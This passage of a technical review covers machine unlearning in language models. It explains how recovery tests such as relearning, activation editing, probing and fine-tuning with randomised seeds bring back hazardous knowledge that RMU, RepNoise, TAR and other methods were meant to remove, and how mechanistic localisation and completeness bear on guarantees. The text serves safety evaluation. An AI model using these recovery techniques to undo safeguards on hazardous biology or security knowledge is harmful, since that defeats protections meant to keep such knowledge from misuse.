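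RMU is the weakest of four methods here but one of the most robust of eight in Jang and colleagues' study. The two studies differ in model, target, prompts and scoring, and any of these could account for the reversal. A ranking from one recovery test therefore shouldn't guide the choice of method for a different target. Tests of a model's answers also miss some leaks entirely. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports that when a model has learned to refuse the questions it was meant to forget, an adversary can reconstruct up to 95% of them just by asking it questions.

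### Reading internal states

Testers with access to activations can look for answers that never reach the output. They can train a linear probe, or they can use the logit lens, which Łucki and colleagues used for the second row of the table. The logit lens converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into token probabilities as though that layer were the last. If the correct letter is the most probable answer at some layer but not at the end, the model computed the answer and then suppressed it.

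A positive result of this kind can be strong evidence if the same probe fails on a model that never learned the subject. This comparison is needed because the probe may have picked up a pattern in the questions, such as the correct option tending to be the longest.

A negative result is weak evidence for removal, because an unlearning method that disrupts the model's computation leaves little in the activations to read. This is presumably why the logit lens and the probes of Jang and colleagues both found almost no knowledge in the RMU model, even though other tests recovered most of it. Probes also found little in the ELM model on the plain questions, but putting the irrelevant text in front improved both the probes' results and the model's own answers, with no change to the weights.

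Altering the activations reveals more. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models to find the directions in which unlearning had shifted them, then removed those directions while the unlearned model ran. This raised the RMU model's score to 64.7% without changing its weights. The answers must still have been in those weights, as in Shone and Dunlap's experiment with K-FADE and CUT.

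### Further training

Fine-tuning is the hardest of these tests to pass and the easiest to misread, because it can teach the model the knowledge again as well as unblock knowledge it still has. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that a test should add as little information as possible to the model, whether through prompts or weight changes.

A recovery test is less likely to reteach the removed knowledge if it trains the model on very little data, or on data about something else. In Łucki and colleagues' study, training on ten examples from the retain set raised the RMU model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology from 29.9% to 61.6%. Ten texts on general biology are very unlikely to have taught the model hundreds of those answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, likewise reversed the effects of unlearning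 with a small and sometimes only loosely related set of data, which they describe as jogging the model's memory.

"Loosely related" leaves room for argument, though, and an unlearning method might withstand a little training while giving way to a lot. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wanted a test that permits a fair amount of training without teaching the answers. They start from an exact idea of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the trained weights, and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if

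I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If history had gone differently and the answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They collect independent facts, meaning that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. They apply unlearning to all of them, then split them at random into a set T, which the adversary may see, and a held-out set V. The adversary trains the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. Training a model on the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain cannot teach it when Pac-Man came out. But if unlearning trained the model to suppress dates in general, training it to give some dates may undo this for the others. Any accuracy on V above the level of guessing must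 therefore come from information that unlearning left in the weights.

Independent facts are hard to find. Many WMDP questions rely on the same information or test the same skill, and strict filtering left only 785 of the 3,260 biology and security questions. Deeb and Roger also used the years of twentieth-century events and groups of unrelated subjects from MMLU. For each dataset, they trained on 628 facts and tested on 157, mostly with Llama 3 8B. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for testing, so a method could not pass just by impairing the model's handling of one format.

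They report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

When unlearning reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers was at least 88% on all three datasets. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, most of the hidden years came back.

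A model with no knowledge still guesses a quarter of the answers correctly, so the recovery rate starts above zero. If the original model scores 60%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 42%, and a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%. That score preserves 79% of the original model's advantage over chance, which still supports the conclusion that most of the information remained.

To find out whether the test can detect well-hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained some. They trained random birthdays into the first half of the layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The retain set contained similar birthdays, so unlearning had to suppress particular people's dates and not dates in general. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. After the model was trained on some of them, accuracy on the others rose to 83%. A check like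 this makes a failure to recover anything far more informative, but few recovery tests include one.

The design could still miss hidden facts if a method hid each one in a separate part of the model, because training on T might then not uncover V. It also doesn't work for abilities. Programming, for instance, can't be split cleanly into T and V, because learning some parts of it helps in learning others.

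### Facts planted by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger's fourth dataset paired invented names with random years of birth, which guaranteed that the facts were independent. No model could already know these facts, so they first had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning. In the first version of the paper, this dataset gave the same result as the others. Then a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, and some names were found to appear more than once with different birthdays. Without the duplicates, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

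A recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, since the original model cannot score more than 100%. Deeb and Roger also applied the same training to a model that had not previously been trained on any of the birthdays, and its accuracy reached 31.2% at best. So by this test, these two methods came close to real removal.

The same methods had failed on facts from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Random birthdays may also be unusually easy to remove because they connect to nothing else the model knows. One dataset of this kind is not enough to separate the two explanations. In either case, a benchmark with planted facts can make unlearning look more effective than it would be on the knowledge developers most want to remove.

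TOFU uses facts about fictional authors, which the model learns through fine-tuning. Good results on TOFU are therefore poor evidence that a method can remove knowledge learned in pretraining, such as virology. But if a method leaves traces of facts planted by fine-tuning, as NPO and AltPO did in the Microsoft study, there is little reason to expect it to do better on knowledge from pretraining.

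### Small changes that reverse a result

Some methods are designed to withstand fine-tuning, and the main evidence that they work is that fine-tuning attacks on them have failed. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined two of these methods, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise pushes a model's representations of harmful requests towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. TAR unlearns hazardous knowledge and then trains the model against simulated attacks. Based on tests with 28 adversaries, its developers claimed that it resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

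Qi and colleagues repeated some of the original attacks on the published models. For RepNoise, they used the same code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which they randomised. They did five runs at each setting, and the original result fell within the range of their results. But at two of the three learning rates (the size of the training steps), the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no protection. Repeating TAR's original attacks with different random seeds also defeated its protection.

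An adversary can run an attack several times and keep the best result, so the average run is the wrong thing to report. If an attack works in one run out of five, a tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of missing it, while an adversary who runs it five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

Qi and colleagues found that other details could change the outcome as much, including the choice of fine-tuning software (even with the same nominal settings), slight changes to the training configuration, and a small change to the template that wraps each question during the test. They also warn that evaluations can overlook a safeguard's side effects. Deeb and Roger's results with RepNoise also depended on the training settings. Once they searched more widely over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

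Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may make an adversary's work harder in some cases. But the published claims were stronger than the tests could support.

### What a good test supports

Suppose a developer runs Deeb and Roger's test on a new method, holding out 157 facts in each of two runs, and the unlearned model scores 27% on the held-out facts after training on the others. The 95% upper bound on its accuracy is about 31%, which is what a model would score if it knew about 8% of the facts and guessed the rest. The developer can then say that an adversary who has the weights and 628 of the facts, and who trains within the range of settings tried, can recover at most about 8% of the others.

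A failure to recover the knowledge is useful evidence if the test was sound. The same procedure should recover knowledge from a model known to be hiding it, since otherwise the attack may be too weak. A model that never learned the facts should score about the same as the unlearned model after the same procedure, and the unlearned model should still work normally on other subjects. The developer should report the attacker's best result from several runs, and a person should check a random sample of any answers that an automatic judge scored.

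The claim would still not cover an adversary who edits activations, or one who trains with a method that the developer left out. Qi and colleagues compare this to safe ratings. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers find this rating useful even though it doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A recovery test can support a similar claim about an unlearned model, as long as the claim specifies the attacker's tools and time.

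## Finding a mechanism and editing it

Mechanistic unlearning has made the most progress on single facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. These are far simpler than a subject like virology, but researchers can trace how a model recalls them, edit the components involved, and compare the result with that of editing other parts of the model.

### How a model recalls a fact

Suppose a model reads "Joe Montana plays the sport of" and continues with "football". It produces the answer at the last token, "of", but the name comes several tokens earlier, and only attention heads can carry information between tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this constraint to trace how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts. They took about 1,200 facts that each model completed correctly and stopped the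 last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. If the right answer became much less likely, the last token had been getting important information from those tokens at those layers.

They concluded that recall has three steps:

1. Early MLPs add information about the athlete to the residual stream at the last token of the name.
2. The words "plays the sport of" pass information about the question to the last token of the prompt.
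3. Attention heads in later layers use that information to copy the matching attribute from the name to the last token.

In the first step, the model collects facts about Montana before it reaches the question, because his name comes before "plays the sport of" and a token cannot attend to later ones. Geva and colleagues converted the stream at the end of his name into words at layer 22 of GPT-J's 28, and the top results included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

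Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced the share of related words at this position by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention. For the last step, blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. For 68% of GPT-2's facts, the attention output in at least one layer pointed more strongly to the right answer than to any other word.

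Researchers call the first step fact lookup and the last one attribute extraction. An edit that breaks lookup should keep Montana's sport out of the residual stream, but if an edit breaks only extraction, the sport still enters the stream, where a probe could read it or a differently worded question could bring it out.

However, some facts are also partly stored in the extraction stage. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights linked the subject to the answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found several independent mechanisms that each contribute to the correct answer. An edit to the early MLPs could leave some of these contributions in place.

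### Ranking components by their effect on the answer

The most common way to find the components behind an answer is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes. If M is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer, the effect of an activation a is

effect(a) = M(first prompt, with a taken from the second) − M(first prompt)

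For example, the second prompt might name a baseball player instead of Montana. If copying one MLP's output from that run into the Montana run makes "football" much less likely, the MLP probably matters for recalling Montana's sport.

Causal tracing is a version of this that starts from a damaged run. The researcher adds random noise to the subject's name, so that the model no longer recognises it, then restores the original activations at one place at a time. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that comes back:

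tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give the example of a prompt asking which city the Space Needle is in. The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 at first and 0.001 after they added noise. If restoring the activations at one layer raised the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect there would be about 0.54.

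Testing every component separately takes many runs. Attribution patching needs only a few runs for the whole model because it estimates each component's effect, multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. These estimates are less accurate than separate tests. All of these methods are forms of output tracing, because they rank components by their effect on the answer.

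Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact in a model with output tracing was almost no help in choosing where to edit it. They tested edits to 652 facts that GPT-J already knew, taken from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true fact with a false alternative. They used ROME, which changes a single MLP matrix, to make the model give the false answer. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

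ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for three other editing methods and for other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up in the residual stream from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Overriding an answer suppresses it but may leave the knowledge in the model. They scored an edit mainly by the probability of the desired answer to the original prompt, and also checked rewordings and similar facts. An edit that suppressed the true answer could therefore score as well as one that removed it. Their experiment shows that location matters little for changing a model's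 answer, but does not test whether it matters for removing the knowledge.

### Editing the lookup stage

Guo, Syed and colleagues investigated this second question in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) and found that the kind of localisation matters. They agree with Hase and colleagues that output tracing is a poor guide to editing. They think it favours extraction components, which affect the answer directly, over the more diffuse lookup stage. So they located the lookup stage by the intermediate state it produces, a representation of the athlete's sport.

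They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They trained linear probes on each layer's activations to predict an athlete's sport. The probes' accuracy rose steeply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so those layers must be adding information about the sport. They therefore treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage.

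Probes need a small set of possible answers, which CounterFact does not have. For those facts, Guo and colleagues used path patching, which measures how much one component affects another along a particular route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt, but replaces the output of one component, the sender, with its value from an altered prompt. The other attention heads stay fixed at their original values, so the change can't travel through them. The researcher records what a second component, the receiver, would compute, then runs the original prompt again with only the receiver changed. Any difference in the answer comes from the sender's influence on the receiver.

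Guo and colleagues took their version of path patching from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), which presents the technique as a rigorous way to state and test claims about localisation. They first used it to find the heads and MLPs that affect the answer directly, which they took to be the extraction stage. They then used it to find the MLPs that affect the answer most through those components, and took these to be the lookup stage.

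### The comparison

To test each localisation, Guo and colleagues trained only the components it had selected. For edits that replaced a true answer with a false one, the loss was

L = λ₁ · L_injection + λ₂ · L_retain + λ₃ · L_SFT

The first term falls as the false answer becomes more likely. The second falls as the model gets better at other facts from the same dataset, and the third as it gets better at predicting ordinary text.

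They changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes, or the answers to 16 or 64 CounterFact questions. They also edited 64 CounterFact facts in four batches of 16. In another task, they changed one sport to golf for every athlete who played it.

For unlearning without a replacement answer, they used a forget loss based on log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct sport. If the loss to be minimised is −log(1 − p), its gradient with respect to the model's raw score for that sport is p. The gradient therefore shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, as it does with NPO.

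The lookup, output-tracing and random selections all had the same number of trainable parameters. Two other baselines had more, because they trained every MLP or the whole model. The results for unlearning all the basketball players were as follows, in per cent:

| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
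| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

The attribution-patching model never answered the original prompt correctly, but it picked the correct answer, basketball, in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. This clear suppression supports the idea that editing the extraction stage leaves the knowledge in place.

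The advantage of lookup over the simpler baselines is much smaller. Training the whole model brought the multiple-choice score down to 19.6%, and training all the MLPs brought it to 27.9%. The questions offered four sports, so a model that knew nothing about these players would be right about a quarter of the time. Lookup's 11.0% is below that level and may not reflect better removal than 19.6%. Since basketball was the right answer for every player in the forget set, a model could also get a low score by avoiding the word "basketball". Lookup and whole-model training also had similar side effects, differing by only 1.8 points on MMLU.

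Giving individual athletes a false sport is a better test, because the model cannot pass by avoiding one word. In this test, only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions. The rate at which the model chose the new answer was more than 40% higher with them than with the other localisations. Lookup edits also gave the best multiple-choice results on CounterFact, with slightly less spillover to similar facts. However, when Guo and colleagues edited the facts in batches, editing random components worked better than lookup edits on reworded prompts.

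### Relearning and probing

Guo and colleagues based their relearning test on Deeb and Roger's design. They trained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information with output tracing, compared with about 20% with lookup.

The gap is large, but the attack was small. With forget sets of 16 and 64 facts, the adversary trained on only 8 or 32, while Deeb and Roger used 628. Training lasted 20 iterations, and a longer attack might have recovered more from the lookup models. Simpler baselines that trained the whole model, all the MLPs, or even randomly chosen components resisted relearning nearly as well as the lookup models. The test shows that output tracing chose a bad place to edit, but it gives much less reason to think the lookup stage is an especially good one.

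If the 20% is the accuracy on the held-out athletes, it is lower than the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, which suggests that the model still tended to give the false answers it had learned. Guo and colleagues always chose the false answer from the two sports that the athlete did not play, so anyone who knows this can rule out the model's new answer. If the sports are equally common, that raises the chance of guessing correctly from a third to a half. An edit of this kind can't be full removal by Deeb and Roger's definition, which requires that the weights reveal nothing about the true answer.

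The other relearning tests were less informative. After Guo and colleagues edited a model to say that all of one sport's athletes play golf, retraining it on half of those athletes restored the correct sport for all the others, whichever components had been edited. This is unsurprising, because the attack has to teach the model only one answer. On CounterFact, relearning recovered no more than 7% whichever localisation was used, so the attack was probably too weak to show a difference between localisations.

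Probes gave more direct evidence about the mechanism. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose sports had not been changed, then applied them to athletes whose sports had. After output-tracing edits, the probes could still read the true sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After lookup edits, they recovered the true sport least often, and the false sport appeared in earlier layers. This is expected if the edit changed the lookup stage, but the test somewhat favours lookup edits because Guo and colleagues had used similar probes to choose which layers to train. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all the MLPs or random MLPs did about as well as the lookup edits.

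They also checked which weights each method relied on, using a mask that set about 6 million of them to zero. Without any localisation, the mask removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads but only 0.10% of those in the lookup MLPs. For attribution patching, the figures were 0.60% and 0.12%. Both results support their explanation. Causal tracing fits it less well, because its mask removed similar shares of the weights in the extraction heads (0.11%), extraction MLPs (0.15%) and lookup MLPs (0.13%).

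Guo and colleagues did not try to give a guarantee. They chose the lookup components partly by hand and left out attention heads that might also help with lookup, and a model may have redundant routes to the same fact. Their evidence concerns short facts with one-word answers. It supports a limited claim about what a weak attack can recover after these edits, and gives no bound for a stronger attack.

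### Removing what facts have in common

Choosing which MLPs to train is a coarse way to target a fact, because each MLP also handles many other facts. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) instead tries to isolate the part of an update specific to the target. Sondej and Yang found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also pushed a model to unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. One way to make "Paris" less likely is to damage the model's concept of a capital, which also affects the fact about Madrid.

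The reason lies in how training computes an update. For one token, let a be the activation entering a weight matrix W, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. With a learning rate η, the update is

ΔW = −η · g aᵀ

The same update changes the output for another fact, with input b, by

ΔW b = −η · (a · b) g

The more the inputs for two facts overlap, the more unlearning one disturbs the other. CIR therefore removes the common part of a before it computes the update. If m is the average activation, scaled to length 1, and v₁ to v_k are the main directions in which activations vary across the forget set, then

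a′ = a − (a · m) m

a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · vᵢ) vᵢ

CIR does the same to the gradient g. Sondej and Yang removed 24 of these directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, as well as the averages. CIR then changes the MLP weights using only what is left, which should be specific to the individual facts.

It also needs a forget loss. Sondej and Yang first tried losses based on the model's output. The best of these stopped the model from recalling a harmful answer, but the model could still recognise the answer in a multiple-choice question. They had more success by disrupting what the MLPs write to the residual stream:

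L_forget = max(0, new MLP output · original MLP output) / average squared length of the original outputs

The loss reaches zero when the new output no longer points in the original direction at all. The method worked best on layers 6 to 12 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. These partly overlap with the lookup layers Guo and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. Both methods are meant to stop the knowledge from entering the residual stream.

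### How well CIR resists relearning

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on 112 biology questions and 165 security questions from WMDP, with three short sentences about each fact as the forget set. After unlearning, they trained the model for 100 epochs on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They stopped CIR when the model's loss on encyclopaedia text had risen by 0.1%. They let the other methods continue until it had risen by 3%, because none of them had lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point under the 0.1% limit.

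After the relearning attack, CIR's reduction in biology accuracy was 80 times that of the best competitor, Circuit Breakers, which disrupts activations in the residual stream. On security questions, it was 30 times as large. These ratios exaggerate the difference because Circuit Breakers' reduction was close to zero. For example, if Circuit Breakers had lowered accuracy by 0.25 percentage points, a reduction 80 times as large would be 20 points.

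The accuracies are more useful. A version of CIR that did not train on a retain set left accuracy at 51% on biology and 41% on security after the attack. The full method did better, but Sondej and Yang say that the security knowledge in particular still came back to a significant extent. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from guessing, since the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the security questions where the attack raised accuracy. The test sets were also small, since a fifth of 112 questions is about 22.

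CIR's results may also help explain why other methods are easy to reverse. Across 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang recorded the model's WMDP accuracy when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Relearning later restored accuracy at most to that level, so it reversed only the forgetting that happened after general damage began.

They think an attacker can repair damage to general representations because ordinary training text uses the same ones. This would explain why Łucki and colleagues could use ten harmless examples to recover dangerous biology knowledge from an RMU model. If the pattern holds more widely, developers could treat a small rise in loss on ordinary text as an early warning that further unlearning will not last. So far the evidence comes from variants of one method, on one model and one subject.

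A forget set written only in English may also leave much of the knowledge available in other languages. In a smaller Llama model, an ordinary unlearning update for the English sentence about Paris had about half as much effect on the German and Spanish versions, 16% as much on the Russian version and 4% as much on the Portuguese version.

CIR is unlikely to remove behaviours unless it is changed substantially. It assumes that directions common to many texts are irrelevant to the target, which is reasonable when the target is an obscure fact about a virus. But Sondej and Yang point out that the representations behind a tendency such as deception may appear in all kinds of text, so CIR could protect what the developer wants to remove.

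### Sparse autoencoder features

Another way to separate a target from everything around it is to use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to express an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here c is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of the corresponding feature, which is zero for most inputs. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, one feature might activate on texts about viruses and another on legal contracts.

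To unlearn a topic, a developer can look for features that are active on the forget set but rarely on the retain set, then set each one to zero or a negative value whenever it activates. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on small Gemma models in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, using WMDP's biology questions. Setting features to zero did not work well, so they had to use negative values. Changing a single feature could make the model lose some of the answers with few side effects outside biology. But when they changed several at once to cover more topics, the side effects were similar to RMU's or worse.

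The method needs negative values, which is a reason to doubt that it removes knowledge. If the features carried all the relevant information, setting them to zero should be enough. A negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction, which could disrupt the answer while leaving the knowledge intact elsewhere in the model.

The intervention also acts on activations while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged, so anyone with the weights could run the model without it. An autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately, so some of the target may lie in the part it misses.

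### Facts that are hard to unlearn

Some facts are harder to unlearn than others, even with the same method. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use each fact's circuit to predict how hard it will be to unlearn. Their score, called circuit-guided unlearning difficulty (CUD), is meant to help researchers choose and study forget sets. They don't propose a new way to edit the model.

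They find each circuit with edge attribution patching, which scores the connections, or edges, between components. For an edge from component u to component v, the basic score is

score(u → v) = Δa_u · ∂M/∂a_v

where Δa_u is the change in u's activation between two prompts and M measures the output. A more accurate version averages the gradient over points between the two prompts. The edges that matter most form the circuit.

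Cheng and colleagues also need examples of easy and hard facts to compare with. They search for a small group of records that a model forgets readily during unlearning and another group that it continues to remember, repeating the process five times and keeping the records that appear every time. They then find a typical circuit for each group. If s_E is the similarity between a new record's circuit and the easy one, and s_H is its similarity to the hard one, the score is

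CUD = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

A record with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.6 gets a score of 0.33, which puts it nearer the easy end.

On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, they used these scores to build an easy and a hard forget set and applied four unlearning methods to each. They scored forgetting from 0 to 100, with higher scores when the model's answers overlapped less with the original ones. The average score was 57.8 for TOFU's usual forget set, 61.1 for the easy set and 43.7 for the hard set. With NPO, the score fell from 54.0 to 35.7 on the hard set. Unlearning the hard sets also damaged retained knowledge more.

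Easy records relied more on connections between early MLPs, while hard ones relied more on later connections and direct links to the output. For example, the connection from MLP 2 to MLP 6 appeared in 46.6% of the easy circuits and 22.6% of the hard ones, while the connection from MLP 9 to the output appeared in 20.0% and 36.0%. Both kinds of record used many of the same connections. Cheng and colleagues did not edit the connections to test whether they cause the difficulty.

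Their measure of success uses only outputs, so a record that scores as easy to unlearn may just be easy to suppress. A developer also has to do some unlearning to calculate CUD, because building the easy and hard examples requires it. Another difficulty measure, based on how much small changes to the weights affect a record's probability, had a correlation of only −0.27 with CUD, so the two often rate different records as hard.

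CUD could still make recovery tests more demanding by helping developers include enough hard records and report the results for those records separately. A developer who tests a method only on easy records may overstate how well it works on the rest. Finding the easy and hard examples for the 400 records in TOFU's forget set took about an hour, which is short enough for an occasional test.

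## Whether the whole mechanism has been found

Guo and colleagues showed that the choice of components to edit makes a difference, but they did not show that they had found every component that can produce a fact. This is a small weakness in a comparison of editing methods but a serious one in a guarantee, because a single route left intact is enough to bring the knowledge back.

The property a guarantee needs is completeness, which means that nothing outside the edited components can produce the target. Let θ_cut be the model's weights with the contribution of those components taken out. The components are complete if

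s(A, θ_cut) ≤ s(A, θ_reference) + ε

for every recovery procedure A within the adversary's access and budget. This is the definition of removal again, applied to what is left of the model after the cut. Finding a mechanism therefore doesn't spare a developer the work of showing removal. It helps only if understanding the mechanism gives some reason to believe the inequality other than a series of failed attacks.

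An argument of that kind needs four premises:

1. The target has a mechanism that researchers can identify.
2. Their tools find all of it.
3. No other part of the model takes over once it is gone.
4. The developer can cut it without cutting what the model should keep.

### Whether there is a mechanism to identify

In a very small network, researchers can read the mechanism from the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies three standard unlearning methods in a two-layer network trained on a logical formula, and treats each clause as a concept. Some neurons encode particular clauses, while others suppress false alarms. After unlearning a clause, a researcher could inspect every weight to see whether any neuron still encodes it. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, so nobody can check it this way.

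Researchers who study language models look for larger units, and the MLP neuron is an obvious candidate. The usual objection is that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents several unrelated concepts in each neuron. The review also notes that a model's concepts need not match anything people have words for, so a researcher could overlook part of a mechanism because it has no natural description.

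In the first part of their neuron study, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, not only at what activates it. Neurons are much more consistent by this measure. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

According to ifeng.com, single facts were more spread out, and most required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. But Shone and Dunlap found that a model recalls a fact through several interpretable paths.

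This supports the premise that facts have identifiable mechanisms. It is weaker evidence that the whole mechanism has been found, because making a model answer wrongly is easier than removing what it knows. A researcher can stop as soon as the answer changes, without identifying any other neurons that also carry the fact but weren't needed to change the answer.

### From most neurons to all of them

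In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons and circuits are legible and that the famous evidence for superposition was misread. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes, which both have. The same neuron also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

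Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that pick up related functions during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The newsletter thezvi quotes his preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a large open model. About 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

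The evidence for such a broad claim is still thin. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The newsletter thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

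Nanda's other objection, which matters more here, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture, Hindustan Times reports. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and a description of each neuron doesn't cover what the pairs do.

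Even Cammarata's own figures would leave large gaps. Suppose that researchers understand 97% of a model's neurons, and that the gaps fall at random. The chance that they understand every neuron in a mechanism of 44 is

0.97^44 ≈ 26%

If an analysis covers 97% of a model and its gaps fall at random, the chance that it includes every neuron in a 273-neuron mechanism is about 0.02%. The gaps probably aren't random, so the actual chance could be higher or lower, but 97% coverage of a model clearly doesn't justify 97% confidence that a mechanism is complete.

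A neuron's description can also be incomplete. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, argues that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. One of its examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" is a good label for most purposes, but a developer who wanted to remove everything about tornadoes would need to know about the rare mode.

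In reply, Cammarata suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than extracting one fuzzy concept such as deception. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, where every piece in place limits where the others can go. If he is right, researchers would establish completeness by mapping the whole model rather than by searching for one target. He calls the most optimistic version of this idea highly speculative. The map would also have to cover more than neurons, because Geva and colleagues found attention heads whose own weights linked a subject to the answer, and a map of MLP neurons would miss them.

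### Parts that take over

Some components do little until another one fails. *Interpretability in the Wild* studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 attention heads, three of which did most of the copying of the right name to the end. Switching off all three reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only about 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

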